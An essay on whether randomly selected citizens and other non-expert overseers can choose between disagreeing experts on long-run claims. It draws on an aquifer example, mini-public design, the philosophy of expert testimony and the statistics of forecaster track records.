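# Can non-expert overseers judge competing expert claims about long-run consequences?

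## The question and the argument behind it

Ministers, legislators, judges and, increasingly, panels of ordinary citizens make decisions using expert forecasts that few of them could have made or checked. This causes little difficulty when the experts agree, but when they disagree, someone without the relevant training has to choose which of them to act on. If the disputed effect is decades away, the decision can't wait until it's clear who was right.

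Suppose a coastal region is deciding whether to let its farms pump more groundwater. One hydrologist models the aquifer and concludes that it will still supply the region's towns in fifty years. Another, using her own model, concludes that seawater will have ruined most of the wells by then. They disagree mainly about how well a layer of clay under the seabed seals the aquifer, and thirty years of well readings fit both models. Both hydrologists publish in good journals, and neither takes money from the farmers. The regional government has given the question to a hundred residents chosen by lot, including a bus driver and a dentist, who have a few weekends to answer it.

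These residents are non-expert overseers, people who must decide or supervise on the basis of expert advice without being experts in the matter. Jurors and judges are often in the same position, and so are most elected legislators. The hydrologists give the residents long-run claims, which concern effects that will be observable only decades or more after the decision. A common objection is that such residents cannot judge the hydrologists, that a short course will not help, that they will side with whoever argues best, and that the region would do better to leave the matter to its elected legislature.

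### How a mini-public works

The hundred residents form a mini-public, a randomly selected group of citizens who hear evidence, deliberate and give a recommendation. A large mini-public is usually called a citizens' assembly, and a smaller one a citizens' jury or panel. Sortition is the general practice of filling a public role by random selection instead of election or appointment. According to the OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation*, public authorities in 28 of the organisation's member countries ran 716 mini-publics between 1979 and 2023, involving more than 80,000 citizens.

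Most organisers recruit in two stages, which Česnulaitytė describes in *Models of representative deliberative processes* (2020). They first post invitations, typically 10,000 to 20,000, to a random part of the population. They then hold a second lottery among those who accept, weighted so that the final group resembles the population in traits such as age, gender, district, and income or education. The group is matched only on the traits the organisers weight for, and people who cannot or do not want to give up their weekends drop out before the second lottery.

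The learning phase comes next. Experts, interest groups and people the decision would affect present their views in person and answer questions, and members get reading material. An assembly may also hold hearings for other citizens or take written submissions. The members then deliberate, usually in small groups with trained facilitators, weigh the options and draft recommendations. They vote on the final set, usually by majority, and the report often includes a minority opinion. The authority that commissioned the process is expected to reply, but in the great majority of cases it has no duty to comply.

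Who picks the experts matters for the objection. Normally the independent team that runs the event does. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, in a companion chapter of the same OECD study, found that experts presented and took questions in 79 per cent of processes, but members had the right to request information or invite their own speakers in only 35 per cent. So the residents may be comparing two hydrologists whom someone else selected, without having seen what the field as a whole thinks.

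The other is time. Citizens' assemblies in the OECD collection averaged 90 members and 18.8 days of meetings spread over about eleven months, though that average rests on six cases. Citizens' juries, which are far more common, averaged 34 members and 4.1 days. The mean across all models was 3.7 days, which had to cover deliberation and drafting as well as learning.

Practitioners consider some questions unsuitable for such a group. Guidance from the Kettering Foundation, which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reprint, excludes issues that are solely technical, such as how well a bed of clay keeps out seawater. Whether to pump is a suitable question because it requires weighing farm incomes now against drinking water later, and hydrologists have no special standing to make that judgment. But the residents can hardly decide whether to pump without taking some view of how well the clay works, or at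 least deciding how to act while that remains unsettled.

Authorities already consult mini-publics on long-run matters. Of the 148 processes the OECD recorded from 2021 to 2023, 60 dealt with the environment. The European Commission's *Citizens deliver recommendations to foster fairness across generations* describes a panel of 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states who met over three weekends in autumn 2025. Their brief included the needs of people not yet born, and they produced 24 recommendations. Winzer (2026), in *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness*, calls this panel a key driver of the strategy the Commission published in March 2026.

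### Proposals that would raise the stakes

An advisory panel that meets for three weekends can do only limited harm if it backs the wrong expert, but some philosophers want to give non-expert overseers much more power.

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill complain that elected officials usually look no more than two to five years ahead. One remedy they propose is a futures assembly, a permanent citizens' assembly with a mandate to represent future generations. Its 50 to 250 members would be chosen at random, serve full-time for around two years and be paid about as much as national legislators. The term is meant to be long enough for members to build some expertise, but short enough to limit the disruption to their lives and the time interest groups have to influence them. Members would set their own agenda, call on experts and convene expert summits. Their advice would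 not bind the government, but John and MacAskill expect that ignoring it would somewhat damage a government's reputation. They also suggest a much stronger reform for the more distant future, which they acknowledge is speculative. An upper house devoted to future generations, perhaps also chosen at random, would have to approve every law.

In *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, John sets out a later version of the design. The assembly has roughly 100 to 600 members, who serve terms of three to five years because John considers anything under three years too short for making policy. Members spend about the first year learning. Academics give seminars and act as consultants, civil servants carry out research that the assembly commissions, and members receive a bonus decades later if a future assembly judges that they did well. In a footnote,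 John concedes that making informed decisions across every policy area might ask too much of any small group of citizens, and suggests that successive assemblies could alternate between general and specialised work.

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposes the most ambitious scheme, which would replace elected legislatures altogether. *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* (Guerrero, 2021) outlines an early version with thirty bodies of 300 people. His 2024 book *Lottocracy* has twenty, each with 450 members and a single policy area such as health care, trade or water. Members would serve three years and a third would leave each year, so at any time two thirds would have at least a year's experience. These 9,000 people would make the law, whereas the futures assembly would only advise on it.

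Experts enter Guerrero's system in a learning phase, before deliberation, drafting and voting. Somebody has to decide who counts as an expert and then which experts get to speak. The first decision might rest on degrees, professional experience and peer-reviewed publications, and speakers would have to explain the basis of their expertise and disclose conflicts of interest. For the second, a critical review of the book in Boston Review describes random selection from a database, supervised by a separate assembly of veteran members. Guerrero admits to "significant concerns and complications" here. His filters would keep out cranks and undisclosed lobbyists, but both hydrologists would pass them.

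### The objection, premise by premise

Laid out in full, the argument against giving overseers like these a real say runs as follows.

1. On long-run claims, overseers depend on experts.
2. When experts disagree, overseers cannot tell which of them is right.
3. A short period of training does not change this.
4. So overseers follow the most persuasive expert.
5. Persuasiveness is a poor sign of accuracy.
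6. So their decisions come out worse than those of an elected legislature.

Few critics assert all six parts of the argument together, but each part has defenders. The reviewer in Boston Review argues for the middle part. The reviewer grants that anyone could learn to assess policy given enough time, but doubts that three years is enough, since members would have to evaluate expert testimony independently as well as understand it. The review cites as evidence that 54 per cent of Americans read at a sixth-grade level, which two years of teaching might raise to the eighth. Reading level is at best an indirect measure of how well someone weighs testimony, but the worry does not depend on that figure. Critics of the futures assembly argue for the next part. They fear that the assembly would reward rhetorical skill and fashionable slogans, and that a complicated but sound case would lose.

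In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, the political theorist Bagg gives a more careful version of the popular argument. He thinks most people can handle complex political questions in a well-designed setting, but that a legislator's job is so large that even the most gifted person would need years to learn it. Long training gives facilitators and well-placed insiders many chances to steer the members, while short training leaves the members more dependent on the facilitators' framing. He therefore worries less about eloquent witnesses than about the people who organize the hearings. He limits the argument to bodies with real legislative power, and believes randomly chosen citizens could judge between rival claimants with very little training where the question is narrow and the standards are well defined. The aquifer dispute is narrow, with one question and two claimants, but there is no agreed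 standard by which a layperson could score the two models.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Premise 2 is less clear, because "cannot tell" could mean two things. The weaker reading is that the residents cannot rerun the models, which is certainly true. The stronger reading is that they also cannot find indirect grounds for trusting one hydrologist more than the other. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called the question of whether novices can find such grounds the novice/two-expert problem. The residents might ask about each hydrologist's track record, meaning how her earlier checkable claims turned out. If she states probabilities, they might also ask about her calibration, meaning how well those probabilities matched what happened. For example, about 70 per cent of the events she gave a 70 per cent chance should have occurred. The objection succeeds only if all such indirect evidence fails or is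 out of the residents' reach.

Even then, premise 4 does not follow from premise 2. Persuasion is a change of belief caused by how a case is presented, whether or not the case is sound, and people who cannot tell who is right are not necessarily open to it. They may keep the opinion they arrived with. They may defer to the hydrologist from the more famous university, where deference means accepting a claim because of who makes it, without relying on one's own assessment of the reasons. They may divide evenly between the two experts. Or they may decline to choose and recommend a small increase in pumping, with test wells near the shore and a rule that pumping stops if the salt reading rises, which could be a good decision whichever hydrologist is right. Premise 4 is a claim about how people behave, so it needs evidence about behaviour.

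Premise 5 also covers two different claims, which a little arithmetic can separate. Let *q* be the probability that the more persuasive of two experts is right, and *f* the probability that the panel sides with that expert. If the panel's choice is otherwise unrelated to who is right, the panel picks the right expert with probability *fq* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*). When *q* is one half, persuasiveness carries no information, and the panel does as well as a coin toss even if it always sides with the more persuasive expert. A panel that usually sides with the more persuasive expert does worse than a coin toss only when *q* is below one half, which means that the more persuasive expert is more often wrong. With invented values of 0.55 for *q* and 0.8 for *f*, the panel is right 53 per cent of the time.

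We cannot use the formula to tell whether 53 per cent is worse than an elected legislature would manage, because it does not include a legislature. Premises 1 and 2 are also true of most legislators, since very few are hydrologists. Someone who accepts premise 6 therefore has to identify something that legislators have and the residents lack, such as permanent staff, long experience or voters to answer to, and show that it improves their choices between experts. Guerrero denies that answering to voters does much good, because he thinks voters know too little to hold anyone to account. The reviewer in Boston Review suggests comparing the panel with rule by experts instead, on the ground that nobody asks a random group to design a bridge. That works when the engineers agree, but here the hydrologists disagree, so someone would still have to decide which of them should rule.

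Greene (2026), in a review of *Lottocracy*, argues that Guerrero's case for lottery-chosen legislatures is entirely comparative, but that he never establishes a standard for comparing institutions across societies with different problems. Guerrero's opponents must also compare institutions, so they need such a standard just as much. Both sides face a further obstacle with long-run claims, since no one will know for fifty years whether the residents, or the legislature in their place, backed the right hydrologist on the aquifer.

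## What a non-expert can use to choose between two experts

Premise 2 of the objection depends on whether the residents can find indirect reasons to trust one hydrologist more than the other. Since the 1980s, philosophers have argued about whether non-experts can find such reasons, and most of their arguments apply to any expert dispute, regardless of how long it takes to learn who was right.

### Whether trust in experts is blind

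In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) mainly defended trust in experts, but he was pessimistic about how well non-experts can choose between them. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, though he had done none of the research. He had failed to master first-year calculus and doubted he could ever follow the physics. He still thought these beliefs were rational, because a layperson can have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons, without knowing what they are. On his view, a rational layperson therefore usually defers. She may put an objection to the expert, but only people with the expert's training can judge whether the objection is any good.

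That works when the experts agree. When they are divided, Hardwig granted that the layperson has no method for deciding. She must suspend belief or, if she can't, form one on an "admittedly nonrational basis". He allowed that she may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. She may also ask other experts which of the two is better, but she then relies on more experts, and the best experts may still disagree. In a later paper he described trust in experts as at least partly blind.

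Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took the word "blind" to mean that laypeople have no rational justification for their trust, and he thought this went too far. He compared the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime and cannot check either story against her own memory. But she can find out whether each witness was really there, and how good each one's eyesight is. Goldman asked whether a novice can run similar checks on experts while remaining a novice, and he listed five places to look:

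- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- the agreement of further experts
- appraisals of the two by other experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records, which he thought might be the best source of all

Goldman wanted grounds for giving one expert more credence than the other, which requires much less than showing who is right. Even so, he called his conclusion "decidedly mixed". He is also closer to Hardwig than the word "blind" suggests, because Hardwig had already accepted evidence about interests and, with reservations, rankings by other experts. Goldman mainly added an account of what a novice can learn from watching experts argue, and a condition on when the agreement of other experts counts.

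### Learning from an argument one cannot check

Goldman divides experts' statements into esoteric and exoteric. An esoteric statement belongs to the field of expertise, and a novice can't tell whether it is true, even if she understands it. "Almost no seawater gets through this clay" is esoteric for the bus driver on the panel. An exoteric statement lies outside the field, and a novice can sometimes check it. "The region drilled its last test well in 2011" is exoteric, since anyone can look it up.

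One of the two ways an expert's argument could help a novice is through direct argumentative justification. She becomes justified in believing the conclusion because she is justified in believing the premises and that they strongly support it. Novices can rarely get this when experts disagree, because many of the premises are esoteric and the opposing expert will usually dispute how well they support the conclusion.

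In indirect argumentative justification, the novice judges from how two experts argue which of them knows more, and infers that this expert is more likely to be right. Suppose the hydrologist who expects the aquifer to last offers an apparent rebuttal to every piece of evidence against her, while her pessimistic colleague offers none. The residents cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but they can see that only she produces them, and one explanation is that she knows more. Goldman calls this advantage in debate dialectical superiority and considers it a reasonable but inconclusive sign of expertise.

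Goldman distinguished dialectical superiority from debating skill, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice. He suggested that quick, smooth replies might also be a sign of mastery, but a much weaker one, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. He credited the legal scholar Scott Brewer with the point that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial courts. Experiments are needed to test whether more polished experts are also more accurate.

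In *Experts*, a later chapter with the same short title as Goldman's paper, Grundmann thinks the warning is fatal. Laypeople can observe whether an expert raises objections and answers them, but a quack may do both as well as anyone. Good objections and correct answers would be a reliable sign of expertise, but laypeople cannot recognize them.

Grundmann's example is a January 2019 debate on the German talk show *Anne Will* between two professors, the lung specialist Dieter Köhler and the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann. The German Society for Pneumology had argued, from about 400 scientific papers, that nitrogen oxides harm old and ill people even below the legal limit of 40 micrograms per cubic metre. Köhler had replied in a paper with 113 co-signatories that if this were true, regular smokers would die within months, since they inhale vastly higher concentrations. In the debate, Köhler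 was quick and his argument sounded like common sense, while Wichmann was awkward and kept citing numbers and studies. According to Grundmann, the audience was baffled and Köhler came across as slightly more convincing. But Köhler had never done research on nitrogen oxides, whereas Wichmann was still studying their toxic effects, and the overwhelming majority of researchers shared Wichmann's view.

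This is good evidence against relying on quick replies, which Goldman himself trusted very little. It is weaker evidence against the narrower test of whether one side leaves objections unanswered. That test is hard to apply during a talk show but easier for a panel that can put the same questions to both experts in writing.

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses a still narrower version, which can only count against an expert. She imagines someone who denies evolution and says that no transitional fossils exist. A palaeontologist describes a line of fossils running from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, in which the hind limbs shrink and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The denier then repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that he has not replied,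 which Anderson calls dialogic irrationality. She admits that he could pass her test by falsely claiming that two of the fossils are reptiles, because that would at least be a reply. So the test identifies people who will not engage with their critics, and both hydrologists would presumably pass it.

### How much agreement is worth

A resident who learns that most other hydrologists side with one of the two will probably want to do the same. Goldman calls this going by the numbers and gives two examples of how it can mislead. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. A rumour is no more credible from the fourth person than from the first if all four heard it from the same source.

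We can make the point exact with the odds form of Bayes' rule, in which we multiply the odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the new evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Let the hypothesis be that the aquifer will last. The two hydrologists disagree and the residents have no reason to favour either, so the odds start at 1 to 1.

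Now suppose three more hydrologists side with the optimist, each judging independently and each right 70 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true. Each is then 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely to say the aquifer will last if that is true as if it is false. Their agreement multiplies the odds that the optimist is right by (7/3)³, or about 12.7, which raises the probability from 50 to 93 per cent.

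Suppose instead that each of the three copies the optimist 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise works out an answer alone with the same 70 per cent accuracy. If the optimist is right, each will agree with her with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. If she is wrong, each will still agree with her with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. The likelihood ratio is 0.94/0.86, or about 1.09, so agreement from all three multiplies the odds that she is right by about 1.3 and raises the probability to just 57 per cent. It would take nearly ten of these colleagues to provide as much evidence as one who always judged independently.

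Goldman's general condition is that a further expert adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when he is right than when he is wrong. Goldman calls someone who is equally likely to agree in both cases a non-discriminating reflector. Her agreement adds no evidence, even if she agrees only 40 per cent of the time, so occasional dissent does not prove independence. An expert can meet the condition without working in isolation. She might run her own experiment, or she might study a colleague's reasons, test them against objections the colleague never considered, and then agree. The residents can ask a third hydrologist which of these she did, and they will understand the answer.

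Overseers cannot safely assume that experts are independent without asking. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may presume independence until we have evidence against it, and so count experts. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field very often learn from the same third person. Three hydrologists might have taken their estimate for the clay from the same textbook. He concluded that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group that is less reliable and independent. He would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

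Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but rejects the principle behind Goldman's argument. Roughly, this principle, which Coady calls the non-independence principle, is that an opinion adds no support to another opinion on which it wholly depends. Coady argues that this is not true in general, that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples of the guru and the rumour are unconvincing.

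The principle fails when someone who copies an expert is better than chance at choosing which one to copy. Suppose a hydrologist from a neighbouring region has no time to study the aquifer, so she adopts the view of whichever of the two experts she considers more careful. If she picks the one who is right 60 per cent of the time, then by Bayes' rule her support multiplies the odds in that expert's favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, although she knows nothing about the clay. She also meets Goldman's condition, since she is more likely to side with the optimist when the optimist is right. The factor of 1.3 above therefore holds only if the three colleagues would have copied the optimist just as often had she been wrong.

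Coady still finds some truth in Goldman's principle, and illustrates it with what economists call information cascades. In a cascade, people choose one after another and can see what earlier people chose. Once the first few agree, it becomes rational for everyone after them to ignore their own evidence and follow, so the later choices add almost no evidence, however many there are. Coady ends with a qualified defence of siding with the majority. Together, the two arguments suggest that a majority should be weighted roughly by the number of separate judgments in it, including judgments about whom to trust.

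### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as another kind of agreement. Universities and professional bodies certify people who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that those institutions consider basic. A doctorate in hydrology is therefore good evidence if hydrology is sound. If the field is mistaken about something, its members will tend to certify people who share the mistake.

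Credentials are also better evidence of how reliable an expert was in the past than of how reliable they are now. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, who was a famous virologist before he began to deny that a virus causes AIDS. High citation counts can mislead too, because researchers cite controversial papers and survey articles especially often.

A financial interest is easier for a layperson to understand. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues, which compared published reports on new cancer drugs by source of funding. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Either way, a company-sponsored report without an unfavourable conclusion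 is weak evidence that the drug is good, because such reports rarely reach one. An unfavourable report from a company would be much more informative.

Goldman worried more about biases that affect a whole field, because a novice will have trouble seeing them. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for grants may habitually exaggerate their results to outsiders. If every hydrologist in the region does this, comparing the two on the panel's list will not reveal the exaggeration.

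### Anderson's checklist

Goldman gives the novice a set of considerations, and Anderson turns similar ones into a procedure. She wants criteria that someone with a high-school education and internet access can apply, because she thinks democracies can legitimately base policy on science only if citizens can judge whom to trust.

Anderson's citizen first ranks people by expertise. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree, scientists from other fields, scientists with a doctorate in the field itself, those who regularly publish research in it, those whose work other experts build on, and finally the leaders of the field. Anderson gives much more weight to the top three groups. Next, the citizen looks for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest, past fraud, cherry-picked data or misrepresentation of opponents. She then checks whether the expert is accountable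 to other researchers. Avoiding peer review, repeating refuted claims and promoting crackpot theories on other subjects count against an expert. Lastly, she looks for a consensus among the trustworthy experts, using literature reviews, surveys of the field and statements by bodies such as national academies.

Anderson tried this on global warming in April 2010, using only Wikipedia and the first few Google results. In one literature review she found, 75 per cent of papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25 per cent took no position and none rejected it. In a survey, 97 per cent of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. Opponents had a petition with 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 signatories claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth science. *Scientific American* had contacted 30 signatories who claimed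 a relevant doctorate and found one active climate researcher among them.

So the check is easy, at least for climate change, but many people don't make it or don't accept the result. Anderson cites experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate experts. When such an expert described global warming as a high risk, 89 per cent of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted him as trustworthy and knowledgeable, compared with 23 per cent of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When an expert with the same credentials called the risk low, 51 per cent of the first group and 86 per cent of the second accepted him. The participants' values strongly affected whose credentials they accepted, though they did not ignore credentials altogether. Anderson concludes that citizens can judge experts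 but are often not disposed to do so.

Her test case was also easy because a large consensus already existed. When the philosopher Michael Fuerstein objected that a similar search on supply-side economics turns up only confusing terminology and no clear consensus, she replied that knowledgeable citizens ought to provide better sources. That may be so, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide now. Until a consensus forms, she advises suspending judgment. Hardwig recommended the same, so although she is optimistic about lay judgment and he is pessimistic, they give the residents the same advice on a dispute like the one over the aquifer.

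### The case for giving up

The most thorough criticism of the attempt to give novices criteria for choosing between experts is Levy's *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024). Levy accepts that Goldman's and Anderson's criteria are the right ones and that people already use them, but he argues that in hard cases a novice needs expertise to apply them.

Agreement among experts counts only if they are suitably independent, and people who reject mainstream climate science say that climate scientists are guilty of groupthink. To assess that charge, a novice would have to know how much scientists in the field ought to rely on each other. All scientists rely heavily on colleagues, and the right amount differs between fields such as glaciology and computational linguistics. Credentials don't settle such disputes either, because both sides usually have some people with excellent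 ones. Each side also accuses the other of having interests at stake, and mainstream scientists do depend on grants and care about prestige. As for dialectical superiority, Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

Levy compares the novice to an expert who judges a question in someone else's field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. A virologist who relies on her own assessment to decide that a lockdown's benefits outweigh its economic costs is not a reliable guide, despite her scientific training. A novice such as a dentist has even less reason to trust his own judgment on that question.

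In Levy's account, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities and scientific academies goes on to trust the people they endorse, and someone who trusts other institutions does the same and may check credentials and funding just as carefully. Levy also suspects that people have usually already applied any criterion that could settle a dispute, so the disputes that persist are the ones the criteria cannot settle. He would rather improve the environment in which people form trust, for example by giving reliable news sources a wider reach and making genuine experts more visible than charlatans.

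Levy is convincing about public controversies in which one side is imitating expertise. He shows that a novice cannot justify her choice of expert to someone who distrusts all her sources. But premise 2 holds only if novices can't choose better than by tossing a coin, and Levy doesn't claim this. He says that people whose trust is already well placed can gain knowledge by extending it to new cases. If most residents rightly trust their national geological survey, its opinion of the two hydrologists is useful to them even though they could not defend it to a determined sceptic. In a footnote he also allows that judging between two answers may take less expertise than working one out alone, because the judge can build on what the experts agree about. The two hydrologists agree on quite a lot, including that their dispute is mainly about the clay.

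His point about honest disagreement is harder to answer. If two competent people with the same well readings cannot settle the question, studying their careers is unlikely to settle it.

### Which cues are cheap to fake

Much of this disagreement is about how easily someone could fake a sign of expertise, and some signs are much easier to fake than others.

Confidence and fluency are the easiest signs of expertise to fake, since a few days of coaching can improve both. Long lists of supporters are nearly as easy to produce. The organisers of the climate petition collected more than 31,000 signatures, and they circulated it with a report that imitated the layout of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and included an invented volume number. Anyone who can set up an institute can award prizes. A single eminent supporter is harder to get, but Levy points out that campaigns against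 mainstream science have repeatedly found one. Climate sceptics had Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and opponents of Covid vaccines had Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology.

Years of recent, peer-reviewed research on the exact question in dispute are hard to fake. Köhler and Wichmann differed in this respect, and Grundmann notes that a quick look at Wikipedia would have shown it. Agreement among most active researchers in a field is even harder to fake, provided that someone neutral does the counting, because a campaign can recruit a few dissenters much more easily than a majority. A conclusion that goes against its funder's interests is also hard to explain as promotion.

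A cue that is hard to fake can still mislead, since researchers may sincerely agree because they have all made the same mistake. It is also easy to cast doubt on such a cue. Anyone can accuse a whole field of groupthink, and a panel may need help from outsiders to judge whether the accusation has merit.

In the aquifer case, most of the cues that take effort to check don't favor either hydrologist, since the two are similar in publications and independence from the farmers. The residents could still learn a good deal from a neutral survey of other hydrologists who have studied the question, especially if it asked how each reached a view. If eight out of ten sided with the pessimist after doing their own work, that would be strong evidence. A five-to-five split would leave the odds about even, but the residents would know they needed a policy they could defend whichever hydrologist was right.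 Most mini-publics, however, don't give their members the right to insist on such a survey.

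## Why distant outcomes weaken track records

The residents could survey other hydrologists to learn what the field believes. To learn whether the field is good at predicting how aquifers behave, they would need its track record, the last source of evidence on Goldman's list. The main difficulty with long-run claims is that very few predictions are old enough to check.

### How a prediction becomes checkable

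Goldman argues that a novice can score an expert's past answers, even though his own description of a novice as someone who doesn't know the right answers seems to rule this out. His reason is that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. For example, in 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to tell. If someone's claims like this repeatedly come true, a novice can infer that she has some special way of knowing, without understanding what it is.

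Some successes are better evidence of expertise than others because they are harder to achieve by luck. A forecaster can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, but the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon could have failed in countless ways. Goldman also thought that a few proven experts could support trust in many more, because they train students and can judge their colleagues. But he accepted that novices rarely have access to experts' track records. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to research how often each witness has been right.

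An astronomer's word is excellent evidence that there will be an eclipse in 2130, more than a century after Goldman wrote, so distance alone does not weaken a track record. Astronomers have used the same method to predict many eclipses that people then saw, and it works the same way for near and remote eclipses. The hydrologists have no comparable record. If one of them made a fifty-year forecast at thirty, nobody can check the outcome until she is eighty. Her teachers' forecasts may be old enough to check by now, but her teachers probably used different models.

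Old forecasts are often hard to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) found it difficult to learn much from past exercises that forecast at least ten years ahead. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, and forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody is still measuring the variable reliably when the date arrives.

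### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose two experts forecast a series of independent events. The first correctly gives every event a 70 per cent chance, and the second gives every event a 50 per cent chance. A novice starts with even odds that the first expert is right. He can multiply those odds by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, each time an event happens, and by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, each time one doesn't.

It is easier to add the logarithms of these factors than to multiply them. The average gain per event, in units of log-likelihood, is

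0.7 × ln(1.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.6) ≈ 0.082

To reach odds of 20 to 1, the novice needs a total of ln(20), or about 3.0, which takes about 36 events. If the experts' questions resolve once a year, he has to wait about 36 years.

Even after 36 events, the odds will have reached 20 to 1 slightly less than half the time, and about 9 per cent of the time the record will favour the wrong expert.

The number of events the novice needs depends heavily on how far apart the experts' forecasts are. If the rival says 60 per cent instead of 50, the novice needs about 139 events. If the truth is 90 per cent and the experts say 90 and 50, he needs only about eight. A track record is therefore most useful when it covers large disagreements over clear-cut events, and small disagreements add almost nothing to it.

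More questions per year would help, but only if their answers are independent. If one layer of clay protects twelve neighbouring wells, a hydrologist who correctly predicts that all twelve will stay fresh has not passed twelve separate tests. Twelve unrelated questions a year would cut the wait to three years, but questions that resolve that quickly are mostly about something other than the state of an aquifer in fifty years.

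### When everyone can see the record

In *Track Records*, Huang built a computer model in which complete, public and correctly scored track records do harm. Simulated scientists try to estimate how often a coin lands heads. In every round, each scientist tosses the coin once and updates her beliefs, some with more error than others. Each also predicts the next toss, and everyone can see the average accuracy of everyone else's predictions.

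In one version, the scientists rank each other by track record but rely only on their own tosses. In the other, most of them also move their beliefs towards those of the colleagues with the best records. Averaged over 600 runs, the scientists were less accurate in the second version, and their standing among their colleagues was much less closely linked to their accuracy.

This happens because early records are mostly luck. The lucky scientists attract followers, and their errors spread. By the time the records are long enough to be informative, the scientists believe nearly the same thing, and their records can no longer show who is more accurate. By the formula above, if the true chance of heads is 70 per cent and two scientists say 70 and 72, it takes about 3,000 tosses to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the one who said 70.

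Accuracy improved greatly when Huang made the scientists wait until round 51 before listening to anyone, and less when half of them randomly chose whom to listen to. Neither change is easy to arrange in real science, where data can be expensive and researchers who ignore prominent colleagues may have trouble publishing.

This model is simple, and Huang discusses a similar but much more encouraging one by Bruner and Holman, in which scientists slowly learn whom to trust. I would not use either to estimate a number of years. But Huang's result suggests that if we ask other hydrologists which of the two is better, their answer may partly reflect who was lucky early in her career, even if they know both records perfectly.

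### Forecasters who know how the test works

The calculation with 36 events assumed that both experts say what they think. An expert who knows how she will be scored might instead choose her forecasts to get a good score. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says 30 per cent every morning is perfectly calibrated, even though she can't predict which days will be wet.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, proved that someone who knows nothing can pass any test in a large class with high probability, whatever happens, by picking her forecasts at random in the right way. The class includes any test that almost always passes an expert who knows the true probabilities and that rejects a forecaster based only on her forecasts and the outcomes so far.

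The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature, which picks the probabilities that govern events and may randomise over them. If the forecaster knew how Nature randomised, she could average over the possibilities to get probabilities that correctly describe what she will observe. A true expert would announce those probabilities, so the test would have to pass her if she did the same. She therefore has a good reply to each of Nature's strategies. The minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, then implies that she has one randomised strategy that works against all of them.

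Some tests avoid the problem, but they need forecasts about situations that did not occur. An evaluator would have to ask the hydrologist what she would have predicted next if last year's readings had been different, and very few real records contain such answers.

The result concerns tests of a single expert. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that track records are much more useful when there are two experts to compare. Like the calculation above, their test compares how much probability each expert gave to what happened. If one of them knows the true probabilities, then with high probability either the test identifies her or her rival's forecasts were close to hers anyway. The evaluator needs no knowledge of the subject and can fix in advance how many forecasts are enough. An ignorant forecaster can no longer rely on averaging over the probabilities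 Nature might have picked, because her informed rival is forecasting from the ones Nature did pick.

Feinberg and Stewart (2008) developed another test of this kind in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*. The evaluator takes only the occasions when, for example, one expert said 70 per cent and the other said 50, and checks how often the event happened. An expert who knows the true probabilities is sure to pass, whatever the others do.

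So the novice/two-expert problem is in one respect easier than judging an expert alone, because the disagreement that troubles the residents also makes a comparison informative. But these theorems are about long series of forecasts, and they are of little use if neither expert is well informed. If both hydrologists are wrong about the clay, a comparison can at best identify the one who is less wrong.

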